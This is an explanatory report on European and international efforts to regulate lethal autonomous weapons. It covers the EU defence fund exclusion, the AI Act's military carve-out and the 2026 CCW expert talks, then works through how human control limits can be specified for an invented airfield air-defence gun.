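The Parliament had more influence when it was writing law. Before the 2018 vote, the Greens/EFA announced in *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) that their initiative would also seek to keep European Defence Fund (EDF) money out of research on such weapons. The Parliament and Council adopted the EDF Regulation in April 2021 with an exclusion in Article 10(6). As an EU regulation, it is directly binding, and a project that falls under the exclusion cannot receive a grant.

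The clause covers the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection ...". Each part of this narrows what it excludes:

- **"Possibility"** means that the weapon must allow human control. It does not mean that someone must exercise it.
- **"Selection and engagement decisions"** means that control has to extend to choosing the target and attacking it. A person who can only steer the drone or switch it off after landing would not be enough.
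- **"Strikes against humans"** leaves out strikes on objects, though it doesn't settle what happens when there are people inside the object.

Article 10(6) also preserves funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

In *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), the law firm CMS writes that, under the regulation, projects involving autonomous weapons "must ensure meaningful human control". This is a stronger requirement than the one in the regulation itself.

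The first is a small drone that a soldier releases over a trench. It has no radio link, because the enemy would jam it, and it uses its camera to find and attack people carrying rifles. The drone selects which person to attack, and nobody can intervene, though the applicants could argue that the soldier exercised control by choosing the trench, the time and the target profile. Lawmakers probably had this kind of weapon in mind, and the Fund should reject it.

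The second drone has a radio link and asks an operator to approve each target, but it can also be set to attack without approval if the link fails. Under a literal reading of the clause, the project is eligible because human control is possible, and a defence ministry that later bought the drone could use either setting. The Commission could read the clause more strictly and require control to remain possible throughout a strike. The project would then be ineligible too, because the second drone operates like the first once the link fails.

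The third is a munition that works like the Harpy but searches for tanks. Its target profile describes a vehicle, which usually has three or four people inside. The Fund can pay for it if "strikes against humans" means only weapons that look for people, but not if the phrase includes any strike expected to kill people. CMS writes of "strikes against individuals", which suggests the narrower reading. That reading would allow many weapons, since armies spend much of their effort on destroying vehicles, guns and radars with people in or near them.

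A land version of the ship gun, built to shoot down drones, would pass easily. Its targets are uncrewed, so it hardly needs the exception for countermeasures. The exception matters more for an automatic air defence weapon that might also fire at crewed aircraft.

Nor does the clause cover decision-support systems, even those that rank people as targets, because they are not themselves weapons.

In July 2026 the Parliament held a workshop on human control, where the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called for limits on military AI in time, space and task. The workshop has no legal force, but the proposal addresses a weakness of the EDF clause, which refers to "the possibility for meaningful human control" without setting any of these limits. The American directive already requires autonomous weapons to keep to the time frame and area that a commander intends. If the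 EDF had a similar condition, applicants would have to state how long their weapon may search, over what area and for what. The Commission's experts could then check the design against much more specific requirements than the current wording provides.

### Whether later programmes repeat it

The exclusion in Article 10(6) applies only to the EDF, so each new EU defence programme needs its own exclusion. Kulueva and Bidas searched the EU's legal database for texts published after July 2023 that mention autonomous weapons. They cite two EU texts from 2023 that prohibit funding for weapons that select and attack people without humans making those decisions, and a 2024 Commission text that rules out buying such weapons. The 2023 texts are probably the emergency laws that subsidised ammunition production and joint procurement after Russia's invasion.

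It is less certain that the exclusion covers all the newer funding. In its reply on drones, the European Commission points to three later instruments. The European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) supports production and joint purchasing. Security Action for Europe (SAFE) offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for joint defence investments, which can include drone fleets. AGILE, which the Commission adopted in March 2026, is meant to bring new defence technology into use quickly. When the Commission discusses whether drones are eligible for EU funding, it focuses on where the components come from. EDIP, for example, caps the share from non-associated countries outside the EU at 35%.

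SAFE matters most here because of its size and because it lends to governments. The EDF mostly supports research and development, whereas a government can use a SAFE loan to buy finished weapons. A drone with two settings could therefore pass the EDF test during development, and the government that later bought it with a SAFE loan would choose which setting to use.

### The AI Act and military systems

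The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to the risk it poses. It does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor uses them.

A company that uses AI to screen job applicants will have to put a person in charge who understands the system's limits, is aware of automation bias and can override or stop the system. EU law places no equivalent duty on an army that uses AI to pick out targets.

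The exclusion depends on what the system is for, so dual-use systems can move in and out of the Act. Suppose a company makes software that recognises people in drone footage:

- If it sells the software only to armies for military use, the Act does not apply.
- If border police later use the same software, the Act may apply to that use, and somebody has to make sure that the system complies.
- If the company sells it for both purposes from the beginning, it has to meet the Act's requirements for the civilian side.
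- If an army adapts a program that was made for civilians, the army's own use is outside the Act.

CMS stresses that other law still covers the excluded systems. The law of armed conflict applies to attacks, export controls can restrict the transfer of models and training data, and data protection law may apply if the system processes personal data. CMS also recommends a new legal review whenever a targeting system's functions change materially. These laws can matter greatly in practice, but none requires a human in the loop.

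Lawmakers excluded military AI from the AI Act largely because of how the EU treaties divide power. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Defence policy decisions generally need unanimity, and the treaties do not allow the EU to pass ordinary legislation in this field. The European Defence Fund (EDF) avoids these limits because its legal basis is industrial and research policy. EU lawmakers can attach conditions to industry funding, but they can't use the same powers to decide which weapons a member state's army uses.

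In its drones resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a binding EU framework on military drone operations that would clarify rules of engagement and include "ethical safeguards", but it also insisted on full respect for national sovereignty. Governments set their own rules of engagement, so a binding framework would probably need their unanimous agreement or a change to the treaties.

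Europe's other general legal text on AI also leaves out its use in war. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, and the EU has signed it. Article 3 puts matters of national defence outside the convention's scope. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law.

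### Strict rule or statement of values

Article 10(6) supports the view that the EU position is strict, because it goes further than existing international law. It bars funding for weapons that international law already prohibits, and separately bars funding for autonomous weapons, which no treaty specifically prohibits and which states may be free to build. The United States has no comparable exclusion and can approve such weapons after review. CMS concludes that the EU will fund defence innovation but not weapons that remove humans from life-and-death targeting decisions.

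CMS reports that the Commission selected 57 projects under the 2025 EDF, for €1.07 billion. The European Parliament put defence investment by EU countries at close to €130 billion for the same year. The annual EDF grants covered by the rule are therefore worth less than 1% of that investment, though they could influence designs that governments later buy in large numbers. A member state can still develop an autonomous drone with national money, and no EU rule aimed at autonomous weapons prevents it.

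Kulueva and Bidas also doubt that non-binding resolutions are enough. They warn that an undefined "meaningful human control" could give a false sense of security, because armed forces could satisfy it with minimal human involvement. They want logs of how each weapon selects its targets, a kill switch and human supervision throughout an operation. These are sensible proposals, but they suggest putting the supervision requirement in an updated version of the 2018 resolution, which would make it non-binding too.

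On balance, the EU position is mostly declaratory, with one real but narrow restriction on its own spending. The Parliament's recent drones resolution supports this view. In it, MEPs asked that money for developing and producing drones depend "exclusively" on "efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance". The heading above that paragraph suggests they meant to exclude environmental and social conditions, but as written the request would also exclude an ethical test like the one in Article 10(6).

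The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund, which would include defence, for the EU budget from 2028 to 2034. In January 2026 the Parliament asked for the fund to keep all the criteria of the existing defence programmes, particularly the EDF and EDIP. The Parliament must agree the fund's rules with the Council, so it will soon have a chance to insist on keeping the exclusion. It could also try to replace "possibility" with a requirement that a person actually exercises control.

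## What European governments have sought in treaty talks

The European Parliament has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018, but only governments can negotiate one. They have held most of their talks in Geneva under the CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The usual precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited the weapon before anyone had used it. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 had joined the laser protocol by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN's conference documents.

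The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons in 2016. In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of a possible agreement that might or might not be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

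### What to ban and what to restrict

Spain and many other states favour a "two-tier approach". The first tier bans autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The second allows the rest, with restrictions on what they may attack, for how long, over what area and on what scale.

A first tier worded like that adds little, because using such weapons is already illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore proposes two bans that go beyond existing law or at least make it more specific. The first covers unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users cannot adequately foresee or control, and the second covers weapons that target people. In the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the second ban applies to any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise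 represents people.

This wording would prohibit the drone that searches a trench for people with rifles, even if everyone in the trench was a soldier. It would allow the munition that searches for tanks, because its target profile describes a vehicle, even though the tank's crew would probably die. It would also allow the ship gun and the Harpy. The wording is clearer than the European Defence Fund's clause on "strikes against humans", which leaves it unclear whether attacks on occupied vehicles are covered.

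The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects. The ICRC also fears that police would use such weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them. Better sensors might weaken the legal argument, but they would not address the other two concerns.

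The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left that treaty, so a similar ban on autonomous weapons may be unpopular with the governments that feel most threatened by Russia.

The ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons that remain legal to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon launched at the wrong moment could hit civilian passengers. The restriction would burden armies somewhat, because soldiers often travel in ordinary vans and pickups, and a person would have to choose those targets.

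### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair revised after each round of talks. The table compares one late draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, with the report the group adopted nine months later. Details of the adopted report come from 日本時事新聞 and from delegates' statements at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

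| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters | Similar, but excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing |
| Unpredictable weapons | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | No specific ban |
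| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgment, exercised directly or indirectly |
| Limits on use | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Appropriate limits on scale, types of target, duration and area |
| Changes the weapon makes itself | No significant change to mission parameters without a person | No agreed limit |
| Stopping it | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Ability to stop or neutralise it, where feasible |
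| Bias | Measures against biased data and automation bias | Measures against biased data and models, and automation bias |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people | Cannot pass to a machine |

The definition in the first row determines which weapons the other rows apply to. It excludes a missile that an officer fires at one chosen ship but includes the ship gun, because the officer who sets the gun's limits chooses neither the incoming object nor the moment of firing. This is close to the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the US delegate praised the definition as flexible and clear. The definition also excludes most decision-support systems. If software ranks a hundred targets and an officer approves one of them and the time of the strike, the elements do not apply, however little the officer knew about the target.

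The experts agreed that control and human judgment are necessary to keep the use of these weapons within the law. Italy's delegate told the preparatory meeting that people can exercise them directly or indirectly. Indirect control presumably includes setting limits in advance, so the officer with two speed limits is probably exercising it. Mexico wanted a clearer definition, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply judgment and control.

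The limits on use are not numerical, so states must decide for themselves what duration or area is appropriate, as American commanders already do under their directive. The list goes further than the directive's engagement clause by including the type of target and the scale of the operation. A commander who releases 50 munitions would have to consider their combined effects as well as the effects of each one. But an earlier clause that restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects" was gone by July, and the ICRC had asked for its stricter form to be restored. The duty to make a weapon stoppable applies only where feasible, which could exempt a munition with no radio link.

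Several delegations complained about what the group had removed from the text. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every previous version. Cuba also objected to the removal of explainability and ethics. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

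France's list of missing elements included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. French policy already rules out weapons that can do this. The December draft contained such a limit, but the group could not agree to keep it. France also wanted more work on the legal review of modified systems, on testing and on how to make accountability work in practice.

Delegates disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain thought they had. Brazil said the group had diluted the prohibitions, and Cuba said the report did not reflect the two-tier approach at all. The ICRC's later criticism, reported by 日本時事新聞, suggests that Brazil was closer to the truth. In the ICRC's view, the experts had failed to agree on the content of any new bans or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of the law of armed conflict. The two tiers remain, but the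 first seems to prohibit nothing that was previously legal.

### Where European governments split

Nearly every European government in these talks says humans must keep control over autonomous weapons. Even Russia says so, though its delegate added that each state should choose its own forms of control and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The other governments differ mainly over whether new rules should be binding and how long to wait for the states that do not want them.

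Austria, Belgium and Ireland want a binding protocol soon. Just before the Review Conference in November, they joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations with a deadline. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle any of the remaining issues.

Switzerland also wants a binding agreement within the CCW, but would accept a package of binding and political commitments. Spain and Italy welcomed the report as a basis for further work and did not insist on a legal form at the September meeting.

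France, Germany and Britain were more careful, and none of them insisted on a treaty. France told the meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work with everyone on a mandate that could win consensus. Germany spoke of deepening work on a "meaningful instrument". Britain wanted a mandate that built on the report and preserved the consensus behind it. France and Germany had also written a paper with Belgium and Singapore that set out options for the next stage, including continuing the existing talks. Belgium then supported the more demanding proposal, while France joined 49 other countries on 22 October in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

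The Netherlands chaired the group of experts, which gave it influence over the text but also a reason to avoid taking sides. In a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen welcomed the September agreement as an important step that his country had helped to shape.

European governments looked more united at the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, so neither Britain nor any EU member opposed the resolution. Excélsior names Iran, China and Saudi Arabia among the abstainers, and the other six could include Europeans.

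Some of the 163 governments that voted for the resolution may prefer a non-binding instrument to a treaty, since the resolution asks for negotiations on an instrument without specifying that it be binding. Support for negotiating has still grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were CCW parties.

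### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. They had very different proposals in front of them:

- **The seven states** wanted a draft protocol by the annual meeting in 2027, with 25 days of negotiations that year.
- **Another proposal** gave negotiators until 2028 to draft a protocol, with 15 days a year.
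- **The United States** wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

日本時事新聞 reports that the United States preferred a non-binding text because governments can revise it as technology changes and apply it immediately, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The US delegation also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if people use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, but a government can drop a non-binding commitment as quickly as it made it.

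The conference ran past its scheduled last day and ended early on 21 November. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) also names Russia and Israel as opponents.

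The parties endorsed the experts' elements and told the group to turn them into an instrument, again without prejudging its nature. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. It must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since the group also works by consensus, the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can block that recommendation too.

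The new mandate goes further than the old one, which called only for elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch said in March that they would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported.

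The parties at the conference also could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and never formally reviewed how states were applying the existing protocols. The final document does not identify who objected. Before the conference, Excélsior reported that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the EU from using the meeting to denounce the war in Ukraine.

### The summits on responsible military AI

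The CCW talks cover only weapons, but a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), also covers decision-support systems and other military software. The Netherlands started the series in 2023, and Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026.

Its final document, *Pathways to Action*, is voluntary. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the German technology site heise, that 35 of the 80 states present endorsed it. Germany did, while the United States and China did not. Signatories accept that governments should assess the risks of military AI in more detail and document decisions so that they can later establish who was accountable. A record of why an officer accepted the third target on a list would fit this recommendation well, and the CCW elements do not require one. No one checks whether signatories keep such records.

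At the summit, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a human must always trigger the weapon was outdated, even for today's conventional weapons. He wanted rules that assign responsibility across the whole chain of command and throughout the system's life. Weeks earlier, the European Parliament had asked for a human in the loop for lethal force. Van der Vlugt is right about the ship gun, and his position matches the Dutch idea of control in the "wider loop". It also shows why an EU common position, which Denise Garcia of the REAIM commission hoped for at the same summit, would be hard to write.

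### Can talks by consensus restrain anyone?

The CCW talks in Geneva have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons in more than ten years, and the states with the most advanced programmes have repeatedly been able to weaken the text. Leaving the CCW would not solve the problem. A group of willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, though Singapore's delegate warned that a treaty without the states that develop and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. Russia, India, South Africa and South Korea opposed moving the talks or splitting them between forums.

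Supporters of the process can reply that wording from Geneva spreads into binding rules. The best example is "meaningful human control". No treaty contains the phrase, but after years of use in Geneva it became a condition for funding from the European Defence Fund.

National policies have also influenced the talks. The experts' draft used "context-appropriate", as the British ministry had in 2022, and dropped "meaningful". Campaigners noticed the change, and the UNODA page for the talks lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The American directive also included limits on time and area before the experts agreed on theirs. Major powers seem most willing to accept wording that describes what they already do, so a consensus text is unlikely to restrain them much.

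It could have more effect on states with less detailed rules, including some in Europe. Germany, for example, agreed to the September elements, which are much more detailed than its 2021 coalition agreement. Its defence ministry could add them to its purchasing rules now, whatever the experts recommend in 2028.

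## How a task and its limits are specified

The limits on autonomous weapons that governments endorsed in Geneva contain no numbers, so somebody has to supply numbers before engineers can build a system or testers can judge whether it fails. This usually takes two kinds of document. One sets requirements for the machine itself, and the other describes the task for each mission, stating the system's purpose and targets, where and when it will be used, and under whose authority.

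In an invented example, an automatic gun protects a military airfield from attack drones, much as the Goalkeeper protects a ship from missiles. Its radar detects a small drone at 4,000 metres. The gun has to fire by the time the drone is 1,000 metres away, or the wreckage may hit parked aircraft. An operator in a control room watches a screen and can veto each engagement.

### Turning a promise into requirements

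One way to start is to break "control" into parts that engineers can work on separately. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on four years of work by a NATO research group. Both work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory. NATO researchers had divided human control into six parts, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose between the possible courses of action
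- power to change what the system does, either live or by setting bounds beforehand
- time to decide
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict how the system will behave

The group then drafted sample requirements in engineering form, where "SHALL" marks an obligation. For example, a system shall give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. It shall also let that person limit its effects by at least one of time, area and permitted behaviour. Before any period without supervision, it shall give people enough information to understand the situation it is likely to meet.

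The square brackets mark values that each project has to fill in, which is reasonable because sufficient time differs between an airfield gun and a submarine. But most of the difficulty lies in choosing these values. A project team that leaves the word "sufficient" instead of writing a figure such as "20 seconds" has only repeated the policy and given testers nothing to check.

Boardman and McNeish also discuss "nominal human control", a phrase from the CCW talks for cases where designers include a person mainly to satisfy a policy. That person lacks the time, understanding or power to change the outcome, but may still take the blame for it. The six parts help identify such cases. If the airfield operator has a veto button but only five seconds to use it, the system meets the requirement for power but probably not the one for time.

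### The fields of a task description

A requirement applies for as long as the gun is in service, while a task description covers only one mission. Here is a possible task description for a single night at the airfield. Its eight fields are a synthesis of directives, treaty drafts and researchers' recommendations, not an official form.

| Field | Entry for the airfield gun |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop attack drones from reaching parked aircraft |
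| Object class | Uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan under three metres, heading for the airfield and sending no friendly identification signal |
| Area | 10 km² around the airfield, except the corridor in which friendly aircraft land |
| Time window | 22:00 to midnight |
| Maximum number of engagements | Three, after which the gun needs new approval |
| When to ask a person | The classification is uncertain, or a crewed aircraft is within 5 km |
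| If the link to the operator fails | Hold fire |
| Who may change the limits | The base's air defence commander; the operator may tighten them but not loosen them |

The purpose is stated for people, since the gun can't use it. If someone later proposes pointing the gun at vehicles near the fence, the stated purpose shows that this is a new task, which needs its own description and probably its own legal review.

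The entry on link failure is the hardest to write. If the gun holds fire, an enemy can disable it by cutting a cable. If it keeps firing, nobody can stop it from shooting at the wrong thing. A second cable reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so the commander has to decide which failure would be worse at the time.

The last field matters because operators under attack will want wider limits. Letting them tighten the limits but not loosen them allows the people closest to events to be cautious without being able to remove the safeguards. It also gives investigators a short list of people to question afterwards.

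### The bandwidth of autonomy as a set

Together the fields define the gun's bandwidth of autonomy. It helps to treat this as a set of permitted states. Let *s* be the current state, which includes the object's apparent class, speed, position and direction, the time, the number of engagements so far and whether the link works. Let *B* be the set of states in which the gun may fire by itself. Then:

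- If *s* is in *B*, the gun fires unless the operator vetoes it.
- If *s* is outside *B*, and the link works and there is enough time, the gun asks the operator and waits.
- In every other case, it holds fire.

Inside the set, the operator supervises the gun and can intervene (on the loop). Outside it, the operator must approve any firing (in the loop). If the operator doesn't answer a request for approval, the gun must not fire. A gun that fires anyway has a wider bandwidth than its task description states.

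A list of minimum and maximum values is often not enough to define *B*, because the limits depend on one another. A speed of 60 m/s might be acceptable only while the link works. A wingspan of two metres might be suspicious at night but normal in the afternoon, when the base flies its own drones. Engineers therefore have to specify combinations of values, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each new quantity.

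The set can also change during a mission, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. In Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, the authority that people delegate to an AI changes according to a formula:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Shared awareness is how closely the person's picture of the situation matches the machine's. Maathuis and Cools ran a computer simulation, without human participants, of a team planning a cyberattack on an air defence network in a coastal city. Trust collapsed faster than the model's oversight could reduce the AI's authority, which then dropped abruptly. The planned attack passed the model's proportionality test for only 44% of the simulated hour.

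The formula can raise authority when uncertainty spikes, although the policy in the same scenario requires authority to fall. At the simulation's starting values of 0.40 for trust and 0.25 for shared awareness, authority keeps rising slightly even if uncertainty is 1, which appears to be the top of the scale (0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25 = 0.0175). An airfield commander would probably do better with fixed triggers, such as "ask about every target if the radar shows more than 20 birds", than with a sum in which trust can cancel out uncertainty.

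### How long a person has to object

The time for a veto is simple to estimate:

time for a veto = (detection range − last safe engagement range) ÷ speed − classification time

Suppose the software needs 15 seconds to classify an object. A drone flying at 50 m/s takes 60 seconds to cover the 3,000 metres between detection and the last point at which the operator can safely fire, so the operator has 45 seconds left. At 150 m/s the drone takes 20 seconds and the operator has 5 left, and at 200 m/s the operator has none.

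These are best cases, because they assume that there is only one drone, that the radar detects it at full range, and that the operator is already looking at the screen. If three drones arrive together at 50 m/s, the operator has an average of 15 seconds for each.

If the ministry fills in "[sufficient time]" as 20 seconds, the operator will have that long to use the veto only against drones slower than about 86 m/s (3,000 ÷ 35), or roughly 310 km/h. To give the operator 20 seconds against a drone at 150 m/s, the radar would have to detect it at 6,250 metres. Faster software alone would not be enough, because the drone's whole approach from 4,000 metres lasts only 20 seconds.

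The operator controls none of the four quantities in the formula. Whoever bought the radar determined the detection range, engineers determined the classification time, the gun's ammunition largely determines the last safe range, and the enemy chooses the speed. Similarly, Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, says in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that the choices that determine human control often come at the design stage, and that there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use.

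Against drones faster than 86 m/s, the commander can either leave the airfield undefended or authorise the gun to fire without a meaningful chance of a veto. The second option is easier to justify than it sounds, because birds and hobbyists' drones don't fly at 310 km/h. A small object at that speed is therefore more likely to be a weapon. The commander could also compensate by narrowing the area and limiting the gun to one engagement. But the task description should then state that nobody supervises these engagements in real time, instead of counting the veto button as supervision.

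### How many mistakes the limits allow

Limits on area and time also determine how often the gun is likely to shoot at something harmless:

expected wrong engagements = area × time × look-alikes per km² per hour × false-alarm rate

A look-alike is a harmless object that the software could mistake for an attack drone, such as a large bird or one of the base's own drones with a broken transmitter. The false-alarm rate is the share of look-alikes that the software gets wrong. With an area of 10 km², a window of two hours, 0.5 look-alikes per km² per hour and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the result is:

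10 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.2

That is one wrong engagement every five nights, before any vetoes. If the commander doubles both the area and the time, the rate rises to 0.8 a night, and the chance of at least one wrong engagement in a night rises from about 18% to about 55%, assuming the errors are independent.

The commander can halve the expected number of mistakes by halving the area or the time, just as engineers could by halving the false-alarm rate. The commander can redraw the area on a map in minutes, while engineers could need months to improve the software. This is a good practical reason to set limits, even if the only concern is wasted ammunition.

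The errors may not be independent, though. If a flock of 30 geese crosses the airfield and the software mistakes one for a drone, it will probably make the same mistake with the others. The average of 0.2 is little help in predicting the errors on such a night, but the maximum of three engagements limits the damage whatever the cause. The average also gives every mistake equal weight, so a careful planner would calculate separately for birds, friendly drones and light aircraft, and accept a much lower figure for the aircraft.

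Each input is an estimate. A false-alarm rate measured on a dry test range may not hold in rain, and the number of look-alikes changes as birds migrate.

### The conditions the design assumes

This is why engineers also state an operational design domain, the conditions they designed and tested a system for. The term comes from self-driving cars, where a domain might be dry motorways in daylight, below a certain speed. For the airfield gun, it could include rain up to 10 mm an hour, wind up to 15 m/s, a minimum drone size and a maximum level of radar jamming.

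Engineers define the domain using evidence about what the gun can do, and the commander writes the task description based on what the mission requires. The task should always fit inside the domain. If the commander wants to use the gun in a snowstorm and nobody has tested it in snow, the commander needs new tests or a different weapon.

Self-driving cars also show the weakness of the method, which is that a domain can include only the conditions that somebody thought of. Schraagen points out that companies test the cars mostly in California and Arizona, where it is sunny, and that the cars have trouble with an endless number of "edge cases", such as broken traffic lights.

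An enemy will also search deliberately for the edges of the gun's domain. If attackers learn that the gun ignores anything with a wingspan above three metres, they will build a drone with a wingspan of 3.1 metres. The gun also has to detect when it has left its domain. It can measure rain directly, but jamming may corrupt the same radar data that the gun would use to detect the jamming. Limits that rely on a clock or a counter are harder for an enemy to interfere with.

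### Control that people exercise in advance

A veto is only one form of control, and it depends on a working link and a slow enough target. The Dutch institute TNO has a prototype system for delegating tasks to robots and a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control, but it gives no technical details of either. Its published research is more specific. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns of control and what each requires of people.

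| Pattern | What people need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person controls in real time | An accurate picture of the current situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Several people control in real time | A complete picture between them, though each may have only part of it | The Reaper, with a pilot, a sensor operator and analysts |
| People give precise instructions beforehand | Ability to foresee every morally important situation | The Harpy |
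| People give a goal beforehand | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | A fictional drone that hunts a person from a photograph |
| People and machines work as a team | Justified trust in the machine | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

Designers have more reason to choose a pattern further down the table when communications are unreliable, radio silence is needed, speeds are high or there are many machines. Unpredictable surroundings and high risk are reasons to choose one further up. Van Diggelen and colleagues want designers to have a compelling reason before they choose one of the later patterns, since each needs more complicated technology and makes it harder to say who is responsible.

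The airfield gun needs two patterns of control at once. The operator controls it in real time against slow drones, but for fast ones the commander has already made the decision by approving the task description. Control then depends on how well the commander foresaw what would fly over the airfield.

A time limit can make foresight easier. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, the Harpy searches for two hours at most, so the person who launches it only has to predict what will happen in that time. They also describe a drone that photographs a village from low altitude along a route that avoids sacred buildings. If it comes across a funeral procession that nobody anticipated, its operator has lost meaningful control, even though the drone follows its instructions perfectly.

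Goals are riskier than instructions because the machine chooses the actions. To control the drone with the photograph, an operator would need to know how it treats bystanders, people who look alike and partly hidden faces. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that no operator is likely to know all this, so the weapon is not under sufficient control. A goal such as "win the battle" would be even worse. They also judge that human-machine teaming is not yet feasible. AI systems have become much more capable since their 2024 conference paper, but greater capability alone does not justify trust.

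### Advance control directives

Planners can prepare this kind of control more thoroughly. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows an idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives to say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. She proposes "advance control directives" for machines that will act when people can't intervene. Each would cover nine subjects:

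1. the system's capabilities and weaknesses
2. the terrain, weather and team it needs
3. the missions it may carry out, and their parameters
4. the legal framework
5. the commander's goals and willingness to take risks
6. who is responsible for which functions
7. safety procedures
8. how to recover a damaged machine
9. what the machine must record for later review

The directive overlaps with a task description but is closer to a full contract. It has no separate heading for the maximum number of engagements or for link failure, although the mission parameters could include a maximum, and the whole directive is meant for periods without contact. Its ninth subject would fill a gap in several national policies on record-keeping.

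Devitt wants commanders to prepare by rehearsing in simulations that run at a human pace. The simulations would slow down fast systems so that people can examine each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people stay alert. An airfield commander could watch a 20-second drone approach stretched to two minutes and discover, for example, that the airfield's gun treats a returning friendly drone as hostile for the first few seconds.

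She also expects planners to write down what the machine will not do. For example, an unmanned vessel on a secret patrol may pass a ship in distress, and someone has to decide beforehand whether it should reveal its position to help. Leaving such a case out of the directive is also a decision for which the commander is responsible.

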